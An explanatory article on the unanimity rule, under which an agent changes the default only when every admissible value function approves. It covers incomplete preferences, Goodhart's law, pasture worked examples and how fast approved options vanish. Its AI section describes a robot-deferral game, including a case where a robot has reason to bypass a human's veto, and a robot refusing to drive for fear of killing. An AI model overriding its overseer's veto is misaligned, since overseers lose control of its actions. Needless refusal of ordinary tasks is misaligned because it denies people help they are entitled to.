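# Acting only on improvements endorsed by every admissible value function

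## Sets of value functions and the unanimity rule

In decision theory, a value function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Economists usually call it a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, it is called a reward function. An agent (a person, a committee or a machine) with one value function can simply choose the option with the highest number. But many agents have several candidate functions that rank the options differently, and nothing settles which one is right.

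One cautious response is for the agent to keep every value function it has not ruled out, and to make a change only if all of them rate it as an improvement. The functions it keeps form the admissible set, and the policy is called the unanimity rule. The rule closely resembles the idea of a Pareto improvement in welfare economics, with value functions in place of people. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

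An improvement is judged against a default, the option that stands if the agent makes no change. For a town that owns a riverside pasture, the default might be to leave the pasture alone. Options often have uncertain results, and decision theorists describe an uncertain option as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A value function rates a lottery by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a function assigns 7 to an orchard and 5 to the bare pasture, and there is one chance in four that a flood destroys the young trees and leaves the pasture as it was. Planting then has an expected value of 3/4 × 7 + 1/4 × 5 = 6.5.

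### Why an agent might keep a set

In the simplest case, the agent's own values may be unsettled. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) describes a decision maker who is unsure about future tastes or attitudes to risk, and who has one utility function for each taste that may turn out to be the real one. It also gives the everyday example of a car buyer who has to weigh price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, because some objectives are independent of one another and cannot be reduced to a common one.

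An agent may also act for several people. A health ministry, for example, serves groups with different interests, each with its own value function, and it may have no good reason to overrule one group in favour of another.

The values may also be definite but unknown to the agent. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) works out which value functions are consistent with partial evidence. Suppose an adviser has learned a few of a client's preferences between pairs of lotteries. Each preference gives an inequality that rules out any function rating the rejected lottery above the chosen one. The set of functions that satisfy every inequality can be large. For example, an adviser who knows only that the town council prefers a footpath to a bare pasture has learned very little about how the council would rate houses there.

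Any of these agents could still reduce the set to one function, say by averaging, and then maximise the average. Many people hesitate to do this because of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone starts aiming at it. Hard optimisation seeks out the options where the measure differs from the real goal. A rule that lets the agent move only when every plausible measure shows a gain is attractive because it makes the flaws of any one measure harder to exploit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in simulations across a wide range of environments that optimising an imperfect proxy reward past some critical point often lowers the true reward (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). The severity depends on the proxy's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and reserves the word "strong"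 for cases where the expected goal falls as the proxy rises. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), those cases arise when extreme discrepancies are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal. Averaging over candidate functions is a partial answer at best, and the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* questions its assumption that the true function comes from the distribution the agent wrote down.

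### The rule stated exactly

Write V for the admissible set, d for the default and x for some other option. In its weak form, which is the standard one, the unanimity rule allows the agent to replace d with x only if

- v(x) ≥ v(d) for every value function v in V, and
- v(x) > v(d) for at least one of them.

The strict form requires v(x) > v(d) for every v in V. An option that passes is an approved option. If any function rates x below d, that rating is a veto and blocks x. If no option passes, the agent stays with the default. The two forms differ only over ties, which the weak form allows. An agent that suspects small errors in the ratings may prefer the strict form, since an apparent tie could be a small loss.

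Approval is different from being undominated. One option dominates another if no function in the set rates it lower than the other and at least one rates it higher. An option is undominated if nothing else on the menu dominates it. Approval compares an option only with the default, while being undominated depends on how it compares with everything available, so an undominated option can still be vetoed. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) makes the same distinction for groups of people. A choice is "non-deteriorating" if every agent finds it at least as good as a reference option, and Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. A choice can have either property without the other.

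### A worked example

In the earlier example of the town and its pasture, the planner has three value functions and cannot rule any of them out. One puts most of the weight on homes and daily use, another on the town's income, and the third on quiet and fresh air.

| Option | Homes and daily use | Town income | Quiet and fresh air | Approved? | Undominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pasture (default) | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | no |
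| Footpath | 6 | 5 | 6 | yes, weak form only | no |
| Orchard | 7 | 6 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Houses | 10 | 9 | 2 | no | yes |
| Car park | 4 | 7 | 1 | no | no |

The footpath matches the pasture on income and beats it on the other functions, so only the weak form approves it. The orchard beats the pasture on all three functions, so both forms approve it. It also beats the footpath on all three, so the footpath is dominated even though the weak form approves it. The houses score highest on two functions, and no other option matches or beats them on all three, so they are undominated. However, they score 2 on quiet against the pasture's 5, which is a veto. The car park has two vetoes, and the houses dominate it.

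Now a councillor points out that the town holds its yearly fair on the pasture, so the planner adds a fourth function for the fair, which gives the pasture 5. A footpath would make the fair easier to reach, orchard trees would take up some of the ground, houses would end the fair, and a car park would do about as well as grass.

| Option | Yearly fair | Approved by all four? | Undominated on all four? |
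|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pasture (default) | 5 | – | no |
| Footpath | 6 | yes, weak form only | yes |
| Orchard | 4 | no | yes |
| Houses | 1 | no | yes |
| Car park | 5 | no | yes |

The orchard was previously the best approved option, but it falls one point short on one new function and is no longer approved. Only the footpath is left, and under the strict form the planner can do nothing. The number of undominated options has risen from two to four, because each new function adds a way in which an option might beat its rivals, making it harder for any option to dominate another.

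### Three basic facts

As the example suggests, adding a function to V can only shrink the set of approved options or leave it unchanged, with one minor exception under the weak form. Under the strict form, if x is not approved, some v in V has v(x) ≤ v(d). That v is still in the set after the addition, so x is still not approved. Under the weak form, the same argument covers every option that some function in V rates below the default. The exception is an option x that every function in V rates exactly equal to the default. The weak form does not approve x, but adding a function that rates x higher would make it approved.

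Replacing a value function v with a·v + b, where a is positive and b is any number, doesn't change which options the unanimity rule approves. The difference between x and the default becomes a·(v(x) − v(d)), which has the same sign as before. The planner therefore doesn't need to decide how many points of income are worth a point of quiet. Rescaling can, however, change the choice made by another cautious policy, which maximises the minimum rating that any function gives. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* contrasts this policy with maximising a weighted sum. In the first table, the minimum-rating policy selects the orchard, whose lowest rating is 6. Dividing the income column by ten doesn't change what the town earns, but the lowest ratings become 0.6 for the orchard and 0.9 for the houses, so the policy selects the houses instead. The unanimity rule approves the same two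 options before and after.

Adding weighted averages of members changes nothing either. Let w be an average of functions in V, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Then w(x) − w(d) is the same weighted average of the differences v(x) − v(d). If none of those differences is negative, neither is their average, so w cannot veto an option that the members let through. If all of them are positive, so is the average, which takes care of the strict form. An option that a member of V vetoes stays out, since that member is still there. And if every member has x tied with d, so does w, which means that the exception above cannot arise. (John Harsanyi's theorem runs in the opposite direction, from unanimity to a weighted sum.)

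An average of the value functions can be added to the set but cannot replace its members. An equal mix of the first and third functions gives the houses (10 + 2)/2 = 6, above the pasture's 5, although the third function alone gives them 2. The average alone would therefore favor the houses, while the unanimity rule rejects them because of the third function.

### Incomplete preferences as unanimity

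So far we have started with a set of value functions and then applied the unanimity rule. Economists have also worked in reverse. They start with an agent's preferences, allow for pairs of options that the agent cannot rank, and ask whether a set of value functions can represent those preferences.

A preference relation records which options an agent considers at least as good as which others. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Standard expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, assumes completeness and derives a single utility function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether the assumption was appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory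 without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory that drops the assumption because he found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint."

Aumann's approach yields a single function that respects every strict preference and every indifference the agent has. As Gorno and Monteiro (2021) explain in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, any option that maximises such a function is undominated, but when two options get the same value, the function does not show whether the agent is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. Adding up the three columns of the first table produces a function of this kind for the dominance relation. The houses have the highest total, 21, and are undominated, but the unanimity rule blocks them.

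A whole set of functions loses none of this information. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the central theorem in 2004, and Leonetti restates and extends it. An agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when every utility function in some set gives p at least as high an expected value as q, provided the agent's preferences satisfy these axioms:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
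- Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they rank against each other (independence).
- If p is at least as good as q all the way along a sequence of pairs that approaches a limit, the ranking also holds at the limit (continuity).

The list does not include completeness. When two functions in the set disagree about a pair, the agent has no ranking of that pair. Independence is the most important condition on the list, and it is not always reasonable. McCarthy and colleagues note that few people's preferences satisfy it when the mixture is coffee, milk and sugar in a cup. It is far more plausible when the mixing is a matter of chance, since only one of the outcomes will happen.

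Nau explains the theorem geometrically for finitely many outcomes. By independence, whether p ranks above q depends only on the difference p − q, which represents a direction of change. The sum of two preferred directions is also preferred because the ranking is transitive, and multiplying a preferred direction by a positive number leaves it preferred. The preferred directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each made up of the directions on which some linear function is zero or more. A linear function of a lottery is the expected value of some utility function. So a direction lies in the cone exactly when moving in that direction does not lower the expected value of any of these utility functions. Restoring completeness widens the cone into a single half-space, which leaves one utility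 function, as in the standard theory.

The choice of set matters less than one might think. Leonetti proves that, for finitely or countably many outcomes, two sets represent the same preferences only if they generate the same collection of functions through rescaling, averaging and taking limits. Rescaling and averaging are the operations in the basic facts above. With uncountably many outcomes, the answer depends on which notion of continuity one assumes. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated, although it holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference order.

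### Staying with the default

An incomplete preference does not settle every choice. The planner's three functions do not rank houses against pasture, and the axioms allow either building the houses or leaving the field alone, so the planner needs some other basis for choosing.

The usual answer comes from the economist Truman Bewley. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops completeness and adds what he calls the inertia assumption, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. If the agent cannot compare the two, it keeps the status quo. Bewley was concerned with beliefs more than values. He wanted a rigorous version of Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the agent knows the odds, and uncertainty, where it does not, so his agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The same logic applies directly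 to a set of value functions. Inertia does not follow from incompleteness, though, so it needs its own defence. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), takes this as its central problem and makes the assumption precise in three different ways.

Bewley uses "only if", so the agent may switch to a preferred alternative but doesn't have to. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) restates the condition as "if and only if", so the agent must switch whenever the alternative is preferred. This determines the choice when there is only one alternative, but when several are approved, the agent still has to pick one.

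Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, supply that last step. They study agents who choose from a finite menu, with or without a default, and impose three conditions. Choices from menus with the same default must be consistent with one another. If an agent might give up a default for another option, that option must be strictly better than the old one when there is no default, and must be the only choice when it is the default. A default that the agent would never keep must not influence the choice. Agents who meet these conditions choose as if they had several criteria. Without a default, they maximise the sum of the criteria. With one, they first discard every option that falls below the default on any criterion, then maximise the sum over the rest. In the first table, the planner would build houses without a default (21 points against 20 for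 the orchard) but plant the orchard if the pasture were the default.

They offer this as a description of how people behave, and cite as evidence an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989. When participants simply chose between two goods, almost half took the first one. When participants received that good at the start and could swap it, around 90 percent kept it. Other economists have criticised experiments of this kind, and even if people do commonly behave this way, it may not be sound. The model also shows a limit of the unanimity rule as a guide to action. The agent can discard options without a common scale, but needs one to add up the criteria. When two approved options each beat the other on some function, the choice between them depends on how much weight each function gets, which the agent kept a set of functions to avoid deciding.

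## What the rule guarantees and which premises it needs

The main attraction of the unanimity rule is that an agent can act safely without finding out which of its value functions is right. The argument has three premises:

1. The true value function, v*, is in the admissible set.
2. The agent rates the options correctly under each function in the set.
3. The default is tolerable.

The argument concludes that every change the agent makes is a real improvement on a tolerable default. If the rule approves x, no value function in the admissible set rates x below the default d. The true value function v* is in the set, so v*(x) ≥ v*(d). The strict form of the rule gives v*(x) > v*(d), but the weak form only ensures that x is no worse than d. For example, if income were all that mattered to the town with the riverside pasture, the footpath would make it no better off.

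The rule guarantees an improvement, but not a large one, and it may rule out an option that would have been far better. For lotteries, it guarantees an improvement only in expected value, so a flood can still ruin an orchard that was a good bet.

When the functions belong to different people, there may be no single true function. Premise 1 then requires the set to include the value function of everyone whose interests count, and the conclusion is that none of these people ends up worse off by their own values.

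### Testing the premises

Premise 1 fails for the planner who has not yet heard about the yearly fair. If the fair is what really matters, approving the orchard was a loss, from 5 to 4. The premise is stricter than necessary, because the guarantee also holds when v* is a weighted average of the members. Even a v* that is neither a member nor such an average can be harmless. Suppose v* puts weight w on the fair and 1 − w on homes. The orchard then scores 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w, which is below 5 only if w is more than two thirds. A missing function therefore does harm only if v* gives it enough weight.

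Premise 2 is partly about forecasting. Under the homes function, the orchard's expected value of 6.5 assumed that a flood had one chance in four and would leave the pasture as it was. If the real chance is one half, and the flood leaves mud worth 1, the expected value is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. The planner would wrongly approve the orchard. Adding more functions may not help, since all of them might rely on the same bad forecast.

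Only mistakes about v* can lead to a harmful approval, while mistakes about other members can at worst block a good option. If the planner knows that each rating is off by at most e, requiring a gain of more than 2e on every function restores the guarantee. But this stricter test can also reject good options. The orchard beats the pasture by 2, 1 and 2 points, so if ratings can be off by half a point, the required gain is more than 1 point and the orchard's income gain of 1 is no longer enough.

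An approved change beats the default even without Premise 3, but if the default is terrible, the change may still be bad. Suppose the river is about to wash the pasture away, and all three functions give the default 1. The weak form now approves the car park, which scores 4, 7 and 1 and had two vetoes before.

### Trivial losses, costly inaction and eccentric members

The rule ignores the size of gains and losses. If the houses scored 1,000 on homes and on income, and 4.99 on quiet, the rule would still reject them because of their quiet score. Defenders can reply that the value functions share no common scale, so nobody can say that 1,000 points of income outweigh a hundredth of a point of quiet.

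That reply only partly succeeds, because differences within one function can be compared. On any scale, a loss of 0.01 on quiet is one three-hundredth of the 3-point loss that the original houses cause. The planner could tolerate small losses, say up to 1 percent of the range from 1 to 7 in the first table, which is 0.06. But a hundred such changes could use up the entire range. An agent with even a rough exchange rate between its functions has good reason to go further and weigh gains against losses. The unanimity rule suits agents that have no such rate or don't trust the one they have.

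The problem gets worse when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss a robot that puts "do not kill" above every other goal. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive out for coffee. Under the unanimity rule, an admissible value function that counts only deaths would also block the trip if it rated staying at home as safer.

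Refusing to act also has consequences. Suppose the lower street will flood without an embankment, so the default scores 1 on homes, 1 on income and 5 on quiet. An embankment would score 6, 6 and 4. The rule rejects it because it scores lower on quiet, and the street floods. Each function rates the default with all its consequences, so the rule does count the harms of inaction, but a single function that gives those harms no weight can block the remedy.

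The best response is to choose the default carefully, and the default doesn't have to be inaction. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which people can safely switch off because a qualified pilot is on board. Where no operator is available, engineers can design a system to move into a fail-safe state. In such cases people have made the third premise true in advance, but nobody has done this for the flooding street.

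The rule also lets a single eccentric function block any change. If 99 functions rate the orchard as an improvement and one, which depends only on the view from the church tower, rates it as worse, the planner must reject the orchard. If the functions are competing hypotheses and the planner can attach rough probabilities to them, the planner can drop the least likely ones. Dropping functions with a combined probability of 1 percent leaves a 99 percent chance that v* is still in the set. That figure covers all the planner's decisions together, because v* is in the set for all of them or for none. Dropping a function is much harder to justify when it represents a person's values.

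### A member who wants others to lose

Some people value harm to others. Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own goods. Carl cares about his own goods too, but subtracts two points for every unit that Ana or Ben gains. A project would give all three people 2 extra units each. Carl's rating changes by 2 − 2 × (2 + 2) = −6, which is a veto, even though he would be materially better off.

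A larger share can remove Carl's objection. If 4 of the same six units go to Carl and 1 each to Ana and Ben, Carl's rating changes by 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and the deal passes the weak form of the rule. Ana and Ben are better off than under the default, but each gets only half of an equal share. In general, if Carl subtracts h points for each unit his neighbours gain, he must receive at least h/(1 + h) of the total gain for the deal to pass, however many neighbours he has. That is two thirds for h = 2 and nine tenths for h = 9.

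One person's resentment of another's gains can leave a third person with nothing. For example, if Carl resents only Ana's gains, the rule allows giving 2 units to Ana, 4 to Carl and none to Ben.

When two people are hostile to each other, the rule can approve making both poorer. Suppose Carl and Dora each add one point for every unit they gain and subtract two for every unit the other gains, with the signs reversed for losses. Giving each of them a unit lowers both ratings by 1. Taking a unit from each raises both ratings by 1, since −1 + 2 = 1, so the rule approves it. This is an improvement by the values they hold, which is all the rule guarantees.

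The post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers this problem for an AI that acts for billions of people. It discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which each person has a delegate who negotiates for them and assumes that a random draw settles the vote. Hostile people do well under that arrangement. Suppose there are a hundred people and a world without the AI is worth 0. Ninety-nine of the delegates would each choose an outcome worth 5 to everyone, and the last would choose one worth −1,000 to everyone else. An ordinary person's expected value from a random draw is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05. That person's delegate should accept any deal better than −5.05, including many that are worse than having no AI. Raising the threatened harm to 10,000 lowers the figure to −95.05.

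The unanimity rule defeats this kind of threat, because any deal below 0 is vetoed. The post accepts that point but argues that the rule then allows nothing at all, because in a large group anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone. Doing nothing can make things worse if the default is a world without the AI. Someone might believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish wrongdoers, and count any world run by an AI that neglects this duty as worse than a world with no AI. The people whom the AI would punish object just as firmly to punishment, so no act satisfies both sides.

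This argument requires at least one person whom no compensation can win over. With h = 2 or h = 9, approved options remain, and the hostile person takes most of the gain. But among billions of people there is very probably someone who would refuse any compensation, so the post is probably right about applying the rule literally to everyone's actual values. The problem is much smaller for one person unsure which moral theory is correct because, as the post observes, the theories that one person takes seriously rarely call for harm to one another.

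Its own remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences the AI adopts about that person. A simple version would delete the terms about Ana and Ben from Carl's function. Carl's rating of the original project then rises by 2, and the equal split passes. But the guarantee no longer covers Carl's actual values, and someone has to decide which terms to delete. Many concerns about other people are benign, such as a parent's wish for a child to stay healthy.

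### How AI researchers have used the idea

Eckersley made an early argument for uncertain objectives in AI in a 2017 NIPS poster and a SafeAI 2019 paper. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in ethics, which prove that no complete ranking of outcomes for a population can satisfy certain strong intuitions all at once.

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox illustrates the pattern. World A has a small population with excellent lives. World A+ adds some people whose lives are worth living but much less good. World B has the same people as A+, all equally well off, at a level above the A+ average but below the level in A. Many people judge that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. The first two judgments imply that B is better than A, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all three.

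Eckersley turns such results into theorems about uncertainty. If the agent may leave some comparisons open, it has to leave at least two open to avoid contradicting any of the judgments, because if only one is open, the others together imply an answer to it that contradicts a judgment. Alternatively, the agent can spread probability over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n judgments, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one judgment has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. In Parfit's case, this lower bound is one third.

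These theorems give an agent a reason to keep several value functions even when it has all the evidence it could want. They don't show that the agent should follow the unanimity rule. Eckersley lists doing nothing as only one of the possible responses for an agent torn between options, and the link between uncertain objectives and fewer severe accidents is only a conjecture. In the MIT Technology Review article *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, Eckersley said that programming in a single objective was inappropriate and "perhaps dangerous" in many high-stakes situations.

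Benavoli and colleagues take a different route and study a game between a human and a robot assistant. The robot's only aim is to serve the human's values, which it has to learn. The human has several value functions, and the game goes as follows:

1. Chance settles the human's value functions and how error-prone the human's judgments are. The robot sees neither.
2. The human reveals some choices between acts, and the robot uses them to form a probability distribution over the value functions.
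3. The robot has a new act x to propose in place of the status quo o. It can carry out x at once, do nothing, or defer to the human.
4. If the robot defers, the human either lets x go ahead or switches the robot off, which leaves o in place.

The payoff is a list of numbers, one for each value function. At the last step, the human allows x only if it dominates o. This is the unanimity rule with the status quo as the default.

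For example, suppose the human has two value functions and doing nothing, o, scores (5, 5). The robot thinks x is equally likely to score (7, 7) or (2, 4), so carrying it out at once has an expected score of (4.5, 5.5). If the robot defers, the human allows x in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, for an average of (6, 6), which is better than either alternative on both functions.

The paper proves that when there is only one value function, deferring to a human who makes no errors is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the human makes errors, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about the human's values. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

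The paper then shows why it matters to allow incomparable options. Suppose someone must choose between the houses, which score (10, 2) on homes and quiet, and the pasture, which scores (5, 5). With weight w on homes, the houses score 2 + 8w and the pasture scores 5, so the houses are better when w is above 3/8. A person whose weight moves above and below 3/8 will choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes one value function will treat this as error, and if it is also certain about the human's values, it will stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices of this kind.

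They conclude that if the human can call options incomparable, deferring to an error-free human is never dominated. That holds if the robot is sure that x and o are comparable, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose o scores (5, 5) and x is equally likely to score (15, 4) or (4, 15). The human would block x in both cases, so deferring yields (5, 5). Carrying out x without deferring has an expected score of (9.5, 9.5), which is better on both functions. The proof treats each function separately, which assumes that the human can get the better of the two acts on every function at once. No single act provides that when x and o are incomparable. In this example, a robot that compares expected scores has a reason to bypass the human and carry out x, even though it knows the human would veto it.

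## How fast approved options disappear as value functions are added

In the pasture example, adding one value function cut the number of approved options from two to one. To see how fast options disappear in general, suppose the agent draws many options at random and compares each with the default. An option's gain under a value function is its rating minus the default's. Suppose each gain is as likely to be positive as negative and is never zero, so that the weak and strict forms of the unanimity rule agree.

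If the functions are independent, knowing the sign of one gain doesn't help the agent predict the others. The probability that all m functions approve an option is then 1/2^m, the same as getting m heads in m coin tosses. Each extra function halves the number of approved options. One option in eight is approved with three functions, one in 1,024 with ten, and about one in 10^30 with a hundred.

The same arithmetic applies to voting bodies. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman measured a body's power to act by the share of possible vote combinations that pass a motion. If all m members have a veto, as every value function does under the unanimity rule, only one combination in 2^m passes. On the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members have a veto. Assuming every member votes yes or no, 57 of 2,048 combinations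 passed a motion in the original council, which had 11 members and needed seven votes, or 2.8 percent. In the enlarged council, which has 15 members and needs nine votes, the share is 848 of 32,768, or 2.6 percent. The five vetoes alone would reduce the share to 1/32, or 3.1 percent, so the other members make little difference.

### Functions that partly agree

The value functions in one agent's admissible set are rarely independent. Often they are rival accounts of the same goal, or they belong to people who share many needs. A simple model writes each gain as a shared part plus a private part:

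gain under function i = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × P_i

All functions share S, while P_i is specific to function i. S and the P_i are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The multipliers give every gain a standard deviation of 1 and any two gains a correlation of ρ. The gains are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1.

At ρ = 1/2 the two multipliers are equal, so the gain under function i is positive exactly when P_i is greater than −S. The rule therefore approves the option when −S is smaller than every one of P_1 to P_m. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −S is another independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of approval is exactly 1/(m + 1). Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular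 spherical simplices*, trace this result to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. With ten functions the probability is 1/11, or about 9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for independent functions. With a hundred it is about 1 percent.

For other values of ρ, each function approves an option with probability Φ(S × √(ρ/(1 − ρ))) when S is fixed, where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below t. The private parts are independent, so all m functions approve with that probability raised to the power m, and averaging over S gives the exact probability of unanimous approval. When m is large, an option needs an S big enough to outweigh the worst of its m private parts, which gets worse only slowly as m grows. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) prove in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima* that the probability falls roughly as m^(−(1−ρ)/ρ), apart from factors that depend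 on the logarithm of m. At ρ = 0.8 the exponent is −1/4, so it takes about sixteen times as many functions to halve the share of approved options. At ρ = 0.2 the exponent is −4, so doubling a large set of functions cuts the share to about a sixteenth.

The table gives the share of options that the rule approves. Its second column makes the correlations easier to picture.

| Correlation ρ | How often two functions agree on the sign of a gain | 3 functions | 10 functions | 100 functions |
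|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | one in 10^30 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 17% | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 35% | 23% | 11% |

The second column is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (2026) also inverts this formula to estimate a correlation from observed agreement. A planner could do the same by counting how often two value functions rank the same option higher in random pairs.

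How fast approved options disappear depends mainly on how much the value functions disagree, and much less on how many there are. A hundred functions with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 leave more options approved than ten with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Adding a near-copy of an existing function removes almost no options. Adding a function unrelated to the rest halves the approved options, whatever the size of the set.

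In practice, some pairs of value functions will be more correlated than others. Slepian's inequality, a standard tool that *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses, shows that raising the correlations while keeping the variances the same never lowers the chance that all the gains are positive. So if every pair has a correlation of at least 1/2, the rule approves at least 1/(m + 1) of the options.

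Correlation within separate pairs is not enough to produce the slower power law, which requires something that the whole set has in common. Suppose ten functions form five pairs, with a correlation of 1/2 inside each pair and none between pairs. Each pair approves with probability 1/3, so all ten approve with probability 1/243, or 0.4 percent. That is about four times the probability for independent functions, but each further pair still divides it by three. For correlations of any pattern, *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) gives a condition under which the factor by which the probability exceeds 1/2^m grows exponentially with m, as it does when functions are paired this way.

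Value functions can also be negatively correlated. If all pairs among m functions are equally correlated, the correlation cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which is −1/2 for three functions. At that limit, an option's gains across the functions always add up to zero, as they do when people divide a fixed budget, so the rule approves nothing.

### More options to choose from

A low approval rate matters less when there are many options. An agent with k yes-or-no choices has 2^k options, one for each combination of answers. If each option has a 1/2^m chance of approval, the average number of approved options is 2^(k−m). A town with 20 such choices has 1,048,576 possible plans, and ten independent functions approve about a thousand of them on average. Each additional choice offsets one additional independent function. If the functions have a correlation of 1/2, the average is 2^k/(m + 1), so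 a hundred functions leave more than 10,000 plans on average.

The average can be badly misleading, however. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) studies a simple neural network model in which M value functions in effect judge plans made up of N two-way choices. Each function has a random weight for each choice, which it adds or subtracts depending on the option chosen. A plan passes if none of its M totals is below zero, so zero serves as the default's value. The average number of passing plans is 2^(N−M), which doesn't drop below 1 until M exceeds N. But there is typically no passing plan once M exceeds about 0.833 × N.

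With 1,000 choices and 900 functions, for example, the average number of passing plans is 2^100, but in almost every draw of the weights, no plan passes. The average is large because in a few rare draws the functions happen to favor the same choices, and an enormous number of plans pass. Huang's proof that no plan passes with more than 0.833 × N functions depends on a numerical condition that plots support but no one has proved. Jian Ding and Nike Sun had earlier shown, under a similar condition, that passing plans can exist below that number.

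Even when approved options exist, the agent has to find them. Testing plans at random takes about 2^m attempts for m independent value functions, which is about a thousand for ten functions and a trillion for forty. A cleverer search can sometimes exploit the structure of the value functions. In *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) study people who own objects and look for a reallocation that is a Pareto improvement, which is the weak form of the rule with current ownership as the default. They show that checking whether one exists is computationally hard, even for two people who value a bundle at the sum of the values of its objects.

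The proof uses a case like this one. Ana owns a boat worth 100 to her and 100.5 to Ben. Ben owns tools worth 200 in total, and he and Ana assign the same whole-number value to each tool. Ben gains from getting the boat only if he gives up tools worth at most 100, and Ana will trade it only for tools worth at least 100. So an improvement exists only if the tools can be split into two groups of equal value. With 40 tools there are about a trillion ways to split them, and no known method for finding an equal split is fast in every case.

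Aziz and colleagues have a fast method for a fixed number of people when the values are small whole numbers. When the number of people isn't fixed, the problem is hard even if each person owns only two objects. The difficulty comes from the default. If nobody owned anything yet, giving each object to whoever values it most would immediately produce an undominated allocation.

### Undominated options become the norm

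Undominated options multiply as approved ones disappear, which also happened in the pasture example. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that, for two random options and m independent functions, the chance that either dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1). The paper comes from many-objective optimisation, which deals with design problems that have more than three goals, such as an aircraft engine controller with eight.

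Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) showed in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* that the average number of undominated options in a random list of n grows like (ln n)^(m−1) for a fixed number m of functions. For short lists there is an exact formula, which Jacobovic and Zuk (2021) restate in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*. With five options, it gives an average of 3.3 undominated options for three functions and 4.1 for four. The pasture example had two undominated options with three functions and four with four.

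Jacobovic and Zuk proved that as the number of options n grows, the chance that a given option is undominated approaches zero if the number of value functions m grows more slowly than ln n, and approaches one if m grows faster. Experiments by Allmendinger and colleagues fit this well, although their options were not independent of one another. They generated random problems with ten yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,024 options (ln 1,024 is about 6.9), and value functions that add up a separate contribution from each choice. Fewer than 5 percent of the options were undominated with two functions, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with twenty.

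Once there are more than 2 × log₂ n value functions, a list of n options typically contains no dominated option (Ilienko and Jin, 2026, *Pareto points in growing dimensions*). For the 2^k options that k yes-or-no choices produce, the threshold is 2k functions. By a rough count, there are about n² ordered pairs of options, and with m functions the first option in a pair dominates the second with probability 1/2^m, so the expected number of such pairs falls to 1 when 2^m = n², or m = 2 × log₂ n.

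The share of undominated options also depends on how correlated the value functions are. In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues generated problems with 18 yes-or-no choices and up to five functions. With five functions, about one option in ten was undominated at a correlation of −0.2, compared with about one in 100,000 when the functions nearly coincided.

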